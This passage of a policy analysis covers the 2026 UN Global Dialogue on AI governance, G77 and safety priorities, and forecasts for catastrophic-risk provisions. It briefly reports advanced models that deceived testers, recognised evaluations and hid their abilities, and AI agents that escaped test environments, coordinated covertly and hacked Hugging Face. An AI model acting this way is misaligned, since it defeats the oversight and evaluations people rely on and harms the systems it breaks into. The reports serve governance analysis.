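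The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, spent the first half of 2026 asking governments and other groups what it should cover. They received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

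These results suggest, with some caution, that governments favour the development frame and everyone else favours the security frame. ITU published the order of priorities without percentages, so the differences could be narrow or wide. Respondents could choose up to four themes, so a ministry that put capacity-building first could have chosen safety too. They also volunteered to take part, so the results are not a representative opinion poll.

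"Safety" also covered very different worries. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the Dialogue to "move beyond a narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and address harms that people already experience in many countries, especially poorer ones. Some of the groups behind the safety ranking may have been thinking more of biased welfare systems or abusive images than of catastrophe.

In April, in comments on the Dialogue's structure, the Group of 77 asked for the program to include practical uses of AI in farming, education and health, and for more time for government speeches. It also asked the co-chairs to avoid simultaneous sessions because its delegations are often small.

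### The panel's report

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, presented the panel's preliminary report, which its members had written in about six weeks. Bengio said nobody yet had a technical way to guarantee that AI would follow human instructions or laws. In tests, advanced models had deceived people, recognized that they were being evaluated and hidden their abilities. Another member cited studies in which attacks on AI coding agents succeeded up to 84 percent of the time.

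According to other findings listed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lagged. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had about 15 percent.

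Ressa told delegates that the forty members had worked by consensus, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also gave an example of a harm unrelated to runaway systems. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The panel made no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs thought that recommendations would politicize its evidence, and resolution 79/325 also discouraged them. Governments used the freedom this gave them to choose the findings that suited them.

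### What governments said in Geneva

Uruguay spoke for the G77. AI, the Group of 77 (2026) declared, is "first and foremost, a development issue". It said the panel's report confirmed what developing countries had been saying about concentrated computing power and unequal access. It then made four requests:

- make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, including technology transfer;
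- put voluntary financing options into operation;
- connect the Dialogue's discussions to practical projects and partnerships;
- make UN bodies work together more closely.

Near the end of its written statement, the G77 also recognized the importance of safe and trustworthy AI, but added that principles must come with "concrete support" so that all countries can apply them. This is a mild form of issue linkage, because the statement contains no threat to refuse safety rules until the support arrives.

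The G77 now asks only for voluntary funding, so it has conceded from the start the point that African governments and donors fought over at the internet summit.

Zambia spoke for a group of friends of AI capacity-building that it leads with China. The group wanted capacity-building at the center of the Dialogue's work. It also proposed sharing risk-assessment tools and safety-test data, and urged states not to use unilateral economic measures. China's industry minister promoted equal rights to AI and open-source models, and added that AI brings unforeseen risks. China's ambassador in Geneva spoke separately on bridging AI divides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

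The EU used the panel's report for the opposite purpose. In its speech, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it called for a credible scientific baseline to avoid a race to the bottom in which companies and countries pursue advances regardless of the consequences. It warned that people could use AI to probe power grids for weaknesses, and asked for timely sharing of information about the most advanced systems. But it proposed no binding rule or new body, and devoted much of the speech to European supercomputers and competitiveness.

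The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation. Five months earlier, the adviser's superior, Michael Kratsios, had complained that the Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", which he wanted to replace with hope (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In Geneva, however, most ministers' speeches were largely about data centers, languages, training and electricity.

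A few leaders of small countries asked for more than the EU did. Luxembourg's prime minister said governments must be ready to set binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles are not enough and countries need auditable rules. Georgia's president spoke of preventing existential risks.

In a transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Malawi's minister explained why poor countries find the security and development frames hard to separate. The minister said that governing AI well requires computing power, experts and steady electricity, and that a country without them must "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". On this view, capacity-building is a safety measure, because a regulator who cannot test a model cannot refuse it on good grounds. Countries that joined the Cartagena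 Protocol had the same problem with genetically modified crops.

Britain had organized the Bletchley summit, but its minister spoke mainly about development, including AI tools in more than 40 African languages and a maternal health service in Kenya. She mentioned risk only when she said the panel could give all countries a shared understanding of what AI can do.

The G77 had asked for more time, but the co-chairs had to end the government session with speakers still waiting. Microphones switched off automatically when a speaker's time ran out, and Uruguay's representative was cut off partway through the fourth G77 request.

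### The co-chairs' four areas

Governments did not negotiate an outcome in Geneva. The co-chairs wrote a summary on their own authority and published it on 8 September. Its abstract, on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, names four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access;
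- gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation;
- everyone must consider human rights throughout AI's life cycle, and in particular protect children;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

The second area is entirely about development, and the first mostly is. The abstract does not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control or testing of advanced models. But the abstract is only a few paragraphs long and the summary runs to 18 pages, so these omissions are better evidence of what the co-chairs chose to put first than of what they left out of the summary.

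Child protection was the one safety subject nearly everyone accepted. Guterres opened the Dialogue by proposing that companies pledge to test any system children can access, block and report sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) also highlights child protection among the co-chairs' themes. Governments give up nothing by supporting it, because the duties fall on companies, and voters of every party approve.

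There is less agreement on human rights than the third area suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, compares the written statements and finds no mention of human rights in those from the G77, the capacity-building group, Türkiye or Japan. It concludes that access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society organizations complained that discussion of human rights was uneven and that they had few chances to speak directly with governments.

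### From "Safety" to "Impact"

Outside the UN, the summits that began at Bletchley changed in the same direction. The first, in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement there.

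Developing countries and their hosts wanted the change so that summits would focus on access and practical use, while the Trump administration wanted summits to stop encouraging regulation. In New Delhi, Kratsios welcomed the new titles but doubted that they were much more than cosmetic, and told delegates that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). An American official and a G77 diplomat can therefore both prefer "impact" to "safety" and still disagree about much else, including whether the UN should have a role.

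The titles also make the change look bigger than it is. The international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley continues under Bengio, and it covers many of the same subjects as the UN panel. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

China has meanwhile been building its own organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. China presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI. Some experts at a July 2026 meeting, summarized by Tanner and colleagues, called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and that China had done more for capacity-building by releasing open models than by diplomacy. With 29 members, it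 is also far from representing the G77 as a whole.

The United States has its own group of partners on AI. In June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a statement favoring growth through AI at a summit on supply chains for chips and minerals. El Salvador joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on these supply chains, while its ambassador was co-chairing the UN Dialogue. Small countries have good reason to take part in both UN talks and initiatives led by a major power, because they have a seat at the UN and may get chips from the United States or China.

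Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that linking these initiatives through the UN cannot counter American and Chinese dominance but could help other countries develop shared safety baselines and bargain together.

Paris eventually produced a safety text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, signed on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The signatories promised more specific actions than those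 at Bletchley had, but far fewer governments took part.

### The autumn of 2026

Safety returned to the UN talks in September, partly because of an incident in July. AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scientific panel described the incident in a thematic brief as the General Assembly opened.

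The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Guterres tried to securitize the issue by listing runaway AI among three existential threats.

On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a briefing on the most advanced models. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and so falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Raising the subject in the Council rather than the Dialogue let France make safety the whole agenda, instead of one of four themes discussed by more than 160 delegations.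 However, the United States and China each have a veto in the Council.

Kratsios answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But the United States had made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so it objected more to the UN's role than to cooperation in general.

The Assembly itself was becoming more divided. In November, a committee draft on AI governance received 79 votes in favour, well below the number of states that had sponsored either of the 2024 resolutions.

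On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This goes well beyond resolution 79/325. His term was due to end five weeks later, so a successor will have to decide whether to pursue it. The main opportunities before the deadline are the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the review of the Global Digital Compact. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are supposed to work toward common understandings on priorities for AI governance, a much more modest goal than a framework with oversight.

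### Scoring the process so far

| Measure | Result by December 2026 | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Both | Safety and capacity gaps are each among the Dialogue's seven subjects |
| Text | Both, with development ahead | Two resolutions centered on development; testing encouraged in one |
| Powers | Neither | A panel that assesses and a Dialogue that discusses |
| Money | Neither | Voluntary financing options and a proposed fund |

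The text is the hardest to score. One could call it an outright win for development, because capacity-building has its own resolution and catastrophic risk does not. But all the main texts include some language on safe systems, and the panel's task under the Compact is to assess risks as well as opportunities.

The development side has gained activity but little new funding. In Geneva, officials reported 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body. More than 20 states had nominated centers for a new training network. Guterres, who in February had set a $3 billion target for a Global Fund for AI, promised to send the Assembly his recommendations for it. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and that public investment in developing countries' capacity was "a rounding error"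 by comparison. Even if the fund met its target, it would equal less than 1 percent of that private investment, and contributions would be voluntary.

### Did the panel move the agenda toward safety?

Some people who follow the process closely think this score misses the main development. Several participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarize were fairly positive about Geneva. They thought the panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. The speakers were anonymous, so it is hard to know whether any had a stake in the panel's success. Others at the meeting found the discussion too abstract.

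Their reading has considerable merit. Before July 2026, UN texts on AI mostly listed accidents and misuse among many other concerns. The panel then told more than 160 governments that nobody knows how to make advanced systems reliably obey, and within three months it had published a brief on agents that escaped from tests. Its members come from every region, so a G77 government can less easily dismiss these warnings as a rich country's worry. The panel's future is also more secure than the Dialogue's, because the panel has a three-year remit and governments have agreed to only one more Dialogue.

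The governments' statements fit this reading less well. The G77 mainly used the parts of the report that supported its case for access, and the co-chairs' four areas are closer to the G77's priorities than to Bengio's. The panel's influence is also hard to measure because France held its Security Council meeting after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and might well have held it without any UN report.

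The panel has probably widened the range of topics diplomats are willing to discuss, and it can do so again each year. But it has not changed what any UN body is allowed to do about a dangerous AI system. If governments let the Dialogue end after May 2027, the panel will lose the meeting where it presents its findings to them.

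## What the record predicts for catastrophic-risk provisions on AI

In eight of the fourteen earlier negotiations, the agreed text followed a security framing at least in part, but none of the fourteen produced inspectors. UN talks on AI will probably follow the same pattern, agreeing soon on language about catastrophic risk but adopting demanding obligations late or never. The table gives five forecasts based on this pattern, ordered from the least demanding provision to the most.

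| Provision | Event | Deadline | Chance | What would count most against the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention in agreed text | The General Assembly adopts a text in 2027 that names loss of human control or catastrophic harm from civilian AI | 31 December 2027 | 75–90% | Governments finish the year's texts on AI without any such words |
| Scientific assessment | The UN panel reports on extreme risks for the New York Dialogue and keeps its mandate to assess them | 31 December 2027 | 85–95% | The Assembly ends the panel or confines it to benefits |
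| Incident reports and contacts | A UN text creates a contact network or voluntary reporting system for civilian AI incidents | 31 December 2028 | 30–45% | Governments accept a firm reporting duty that brings the other states no help |
| Red lines | The United States and China both accept a UN text forbidding a named civilian use or capability that could cause mass harm | 31 December 2028 | 5–12% | Either accepts a ban on something it wants to build |
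| Inspection | International inspectors gain the right to examine AI developers in both the United States and China | 31 December 2030 | 1–3% | Either country admits them without the same right over the other |

The ranges are judgments based on the earlier cases and adjusted for what differs now. An event with a 10 percent chance sometimes happens, so one surprise would not discredit a forecast. The last column therefore lists what would most weaken the explanation behind the forecasts, which is that states accept burdensome rules when they want them for their own reasons or when others can withhold something they need.

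Two meetings will provide early evidence. The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). Governments then review the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. They can negotiate a text at the review but not at the Dialogue.

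### A mention in agreed text

The closest precedent is the Geneva Declaration of 2003. Russia did not get the negotiations it requested on network security, but its warning about threats to states stayed in a text about development. Delegations give up little by accepting a warning, and those that want something else in the text don't have much reason to oppose it.

Supporters of a warning on AI can already draw on wording from a September 2026 statement on frontier models (the most capable AI systems), issued by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The statement describes AI systems that escaped safety tests and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories included Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China,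 Britain, France, Japan or India.

The main opponent would be the United States. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the Assembly has recently been willing to outvote the United States, so American opposition is more likely to prevent consensus than to keep the provisions out of the text. The G77 would probably ask for a matching paragraph on capacity-building, which costs donors nothing if it names no sum.

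An operative paragraph that asks someone to act on these dangers is less likely, at about 30 to 45 percent by the same date. If the New York co-chairs leave loss of control out of their summary, the estimate for a bare mention should fall to perhaps 60 to 75 percent.

### Regular scientific assessment

This forecast is the safest because the panel exists, its members' terms run into 2029, and only two states voted against them. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), New York University's Center on International Cooperation also urges the new co-chairs to build the second Dialogue around the panel's work.

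Catastrophic-risk provisions are in greater danger of being diluted than of being abolished. The AI panel already has to cover opportunities as well as risks, as do the experts on synthetic biology under the Convention on Biological Diversity. The panel's supporters will probably have to offer more work on languages, farming and health to keep the G77 interested, and that work will take up time that the panel's forty members could spend on risks. In 2025, governments left out a formal duty for the panel to issue warnings between its yearly reports. There is perhaps a 15 to 25 percent chance that they will add one by the end of 2028.

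*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), from the same New York University center, proposes that the panel go further and work with national regulators to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework would contain shared tests, agreed risk categories, thresholds at which developers must disclose information, and minimum transparency standards. The paper pairs it with a framework on access that includes regional computing centers, datasets in many languages and a voluntary fund.

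The pairing is sensible because it offers something to both camps. But developers could end up with firm disclosure thresholds while poorer countries received only what donors chose to give, and the G77 has been left dependent on donors in this way before. The timetable has also slipped. The plan called for governments to endorse its outline within six months and a finished text within 24, but they negotiated no outcome in Geneva. There is perhaps an 8 to 15 percent chance that a UN text will adopt a common evaluation framework by the end of 2028. Countries with their own testing institutes may find it easier to agree on methods among themselves.

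### Incident reports and emergency contacts

Two precedents suggest very different timelines for AI provisions. The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents opened in 2024, twenty years after the first expert group on information security met. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and a companion convention on assistance the same day. The notification duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may choose to report.

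Chernobyl had spread radiation across Europe before Soviet authorities admitted the accident, so the value of a warning was clear to everyone. AI has not yet caused a comparable cross-border disaster. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face alarmed specialists but did not harm most governments. An AI accident that shut down hospitals or power in several countries might raise the chance of a UN reporting system to 60 or 70 percent.

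The 21 signatories want governments to share reports of serious incidents. The G77 would probably join them if the system also offered help. The United States already wants such warnings from China but opposes a larger UN role. Companies fear that a report would reveal a flaw before they had fixed it. A workable proposal would keep developers' reports confidential and give everyone else technical help. Diplomats could also save years by extending the cyber directory to cover AI, since an AI agent breaking into a company's network is already a cyber incident. A binding duty to report is much less likely, with about a 1 to 4 percent chance by the end of 2028.

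### Red lines

In September 2025 an open letter, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits "with robust enforcement mechanisms". MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Less than a month remains, and the chance that governments will meet the deadline is below 1 percent. The Dialogue cannot negotiate such an agreement, and governments would take far longer to settle enforcement than wording.

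The Global South Alliance, a network of civil society groups, also asked for red lines in its April 2026 submission to the Dialogue. It wanted agreed definitions, a shared understanding of how to carry out moratoria on unacceptable systems, and effective financing. But it based its red lines on human rights and warned against a debate "shaped primarily by hypothetical future risks". The open letter was concerned with engineered pandemics and loss of human control as well as rights. The two groups could therefore both campaign for "red lines" and then disagree about which systems to prohibit. Vague wording made the Tunis agreement on the internet possible, but a vague prohibition would not work, because a company has to know what it may not build.

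The best precedent for a red line is the 1963 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which both superpowers accepted because neither much wanted the weapons. By that logic, a ban on releasing models that guide amateurs through making a pathogen is more likely to succeed than a ban on AI that improves itself without human approval, because neither Washington nor Beijing gains from the release of such models, while companies in both countries may want self-improving AI. In return, China might ask for limits on export controls, the United States for a text without a UN enforcer, and the G77 for access to the systems that remain legal. The chance of a named prohibition by the end of 2028 rises to about 20 to 30 percent if a majority is willing to adopt one without the United States or China, but the ban would then not cover most leading developers.

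General wording, such as the Assembly's existing call on states not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law, should not count as a catastrophic-risk provision. A ban on sexual images of children should not count either, because it would address a terrible harm of a different kind. Nuclear weapons also fall outside this forecast because the Dialogue covers only civilian AI. In September 2025 the Dutch prime minister urged UN members to sign a binding agreement to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025). That proposal may have better prospects than any civilian red line, since neither the United States nor China is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

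### Inspection of developers

The chance that AI negotiations produce inspectors within four years is below 6 percent. None of fourteen earlier negotiations produced them. From this record alone, Laplace's rule of succession, (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2), gives the next attempt a 1/16 chance, or about 6 percent. Counting only the eight or so separate bargains gives 1/10. Both figures are too high because four years is a short window and two rivals would have to admit inspectors at once. Nuclear inspections under a near-universal treaty took 22 years from the first American proposal.

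*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This may well be technically feasible, but getting governments to consent is harder. The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001 partly to protect company secrets, and an AI developer's secrets are worth at least as much. The 21 signatories asked UN members only to "consider" a body that would verify compliance. Guterres has called for international oversight (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), but his call has only about a 1 to 4 percent chance of producing an agreed framework with independent oversight by his deadline of November 2027.

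Inspection might first arrive as a condition of chip exports, a form this forecast excludes. Nuclear suppliers could insist on inspecting countries that bought their fuel, and a state that exports advanced chips could likewise demand access to the data centers that use them. Inspectors would then visit importing countries while the leading laboratories in California and Beijing stayed closed to them. India objected to this kind of unequal treatment in nuclear inspections in the 1950s. Extending inspections to the leading developers would require the United States and China to offer each other equal access and credible protection for secrets unrelated to safety.

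### One clause, drafted twice

A sponsor's wording of an incident-reporting clause could decide whether the clause survives. Both drafts here are invented, but they take their definition of an incident from *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished. The piece lists events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards and a significant loss of control. It also suggests reporting incidents within about 72 hours, the window in a New York state law.

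The security draft reads:

> Calls upon States in which companies develop advanced AI models to report every critical safety incident to the Secretary-General within 72 hours.

The shared-service draft reads:

> Requests the Secretary-General to operate, with a budget of $12 million a year, a network of national contact points through which any State may give or receive warnings of serious AI incidents and request technical help.

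At the first reading of the security draft, the EU and Canada speak in favor. The United States says that it already has a channel with China and that collecting such reports is not the UN's role. China wants the draft to include the words "in accordance with national law". Several delegations worry that if 193 governments can read a report, some will learn from it how to exploit the flaw. The G77 has no strong objection, since few of its members have frontier developers, but it asks what a country without engineers is supposed to do with a warning, which the draft does not address.

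The facilitators look for wording that everyone can accept. They change "calls upon" to "encourages" and "within 72 hours" to "in a timely manner", and they remove the reference to the Secretary-General. After two more readings, the clause only encourages states to consider sharing information on serious incidents, as appropriate.

The shared-service draft has much more support at the start. The G77 sponsors it, and China agrees once the text excludes military systems. The EU likes the network but wants voluntary funding. The United States opposes both the network and paying for it from the UN's regular budget, although its 22 percent share would be only about $2.6 million a year. The Fifth Committee receives a statement of the cost, and donors propose running the network "within existing resources". In the last week, the sponsors accept a voluntary fund in place of the fixed budget and keep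 the contact points. If $8 million of the original sum had been for technical help, the roughly 130 G77 members would have lost an average of about $60,000 each per year, enough for training but not for a team of investigators.

If the United States then refused to join consensus on either draft and the sponsors called a vote, the security draft would lose most of its value, because it depended on American reports. The network in the other draft would still work among its members. A hospital in Nairobi that noticed a model behaving dangerously could still warn one in Jakarta. Similarly, countries could apply the Cartagena Protocol's import rules to American maize without American consent.

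The network may learn of an accident only after it has harmed users, even if the developer has known for weeks. Members could reduce that delay by requiring companies that sell AI to government ministries to send incident reports to the national contact point. They could also copy the influenza framework and charge companies for using the shared reports. Either step would give the sponsors some leverage, which a request for voluntary funds does not. Most of the 30 to 45 percent chance for incident reporting therefore depends on something like the shared-service draft.

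### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The case for higher estimates rests largely on recent talks between the United States and China. The GCSP article names four dangers that recur in policy documents from very different governments:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- help with biological or chemical weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- autonomous systems that their operators cannot control.

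The article promotes a report by a think tank that has reason to stress agreement, because it wants a global compact on these dangers. But the two governments' own actions support part of the article's account.

In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). By 26 September, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue (Wu, *China and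 the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety at the meeting. Bessent added that the presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

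These are real steps, but few details are public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes the same lack of detail in the military understanding. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and the United States tightened limits on chip sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

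In a hopeful precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link in June 1963 and supported a UN ban on bombs in orbit four months later. A private channel can come before a public rule, but it can also make a UN rule seem unnecessary, since two governments that warn each other directly gain little by telling 191 others. The talks therefore justify somewhat higher estimates for incident reporting and for one red line that is easy to accept, but they barely change the estimate for inspection. A useful sign would be a joint, published definition of an AI incident, which other governments could then copy into a UN text as wording that both powers had accepted. The chance of such a definition by the end of 2027 is perhaps 25 to 40 percent.

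### Where the earlier cases may mislead

Critics of the comparison point out that a few companies control frontier AI, but earlier technologies were concentrated too. Camelli and de Mooij cite ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have none. In 1998 three countries grew about 99 percent of the world's modified crops, and importers still won the right to refuse them. Only four states have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and they have reached no agreement on such weapons. Concentration made compliance easier to check in both cases, but only the crop exporters depended on other countries, whose markets they needed.

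AI companies also need foreign customers, especially governments and large firms. But the comparison with maize is weaker for border controls, because software doesn't pass through a port. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither an importing country nor an inspector can recall them. Negotiators on pathogens face the same problem with genetic sequences in open databases.

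Companies may also make their own rules first. After a White House meeting in September 2026, AI executives signed what they called a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The record gives little reason to rely on such promises when keeping them becomes expensive. The influenza framework worked better because companies signed contracts and received virus samples in return.

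The objection about speed is harder to answer. The biosafety talks took about four years. The UN panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, it would double roughly seven to twelve times in four years, so agents that handled one-hour tasks when talks began would handle tasks of 128 to 4,096 hours when they ended. The area under modified crops grew about 23-fold during the biosafety talks, which was enough to shift the negotiation from seeds to the world's food trade.

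Rapid technical change does the most harm to rules with fixed technical limits. The GCSP article reports growing agreement on treating a model as frontier if its training used around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After four years, a model as capable as one that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 6 × 10²⁴, so the rule would not cover it even though it would be just as dangerous. A treaty can ask experts to revise the number regularly, but governments would have to trust the experts with that power. Contact lists and yearly reports stay useful for longer because they do not depend on a number. The response to Chernobyl also showed that governments can act within months when the rule is narrow and the harm is recent.

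Finally, countries may reach the decisive agreement outside the UN. The record supports this objection: the superpowers settled much of the Outer Space Treaty between themselves, and the United States later used the Artemis Accords to avoid a committee where others could block it. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The five forecasts would not capture a major agreement at the G20 or between the United States and China, so they are poor estimates of whether the world will get rules of any kind.

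The UN could still matter after such a deal. In 1963 the General Assembly turned an understanding between two governments into a standard for all governments within weeks. If the G20 agreed on incident reports in 2027, the Compact review would be a natural place for other countries to ask for access to the warnings, though by joining late they would have little chance to change the terms.

### Are safety and development opposed?

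Some participants think it is a mistake to set security against development, because poorer countries also bear the risks. The Global South Alliance warned of companies testing experimental AI in countries with no rules, and noted that those countries mostly use systems developed elsewhere. A country with few security specialists will recover more slowly from an AI-assisted attack on its power grid, and one with few hospital beds will suffer more in an engineered pandemic. People in such countries therefore have at least as much reason to want safe models as people in California.

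The 21 signatories accepted part of this argument and asked that countries in every region have access to the scientific expertise and trusted evaluation needed to judge frontier systems. An international group with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge reached a similar position in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which proposes a single UN-centered framework for both safety and equal access to AI.

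Countries need both capacity-building and protection from catastrophic risk, but in a negotiation one can crowd out the other because money, expert time and space in the text are limited. At the 2024 UN biodiversity conference in Cali, governments turned toward capacity-building on synthetic biology and did not explicitly continue their early-warning work, although in principle they could have done both. A minister with a small budget may also reasonably prefer to fund clean water this year rather than protection from an AI disaster that may never happen.

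Security and development aims fit together best when the same spending serves both. A laboratory that can test a model for a bank in Lagos can also check whether the model helps people make pathogens, and a team that responds to ordinary cyberattacks can respond to one by an AI agent. The G77's four requests in Geneva did not include testing laboratories or incident response by name. If the G77 asks for either in its New York statement, the chance of a UN incident network should rise to perhaps 40 to 55 percent, because a large coalition would then want the same thing as safety advocates.
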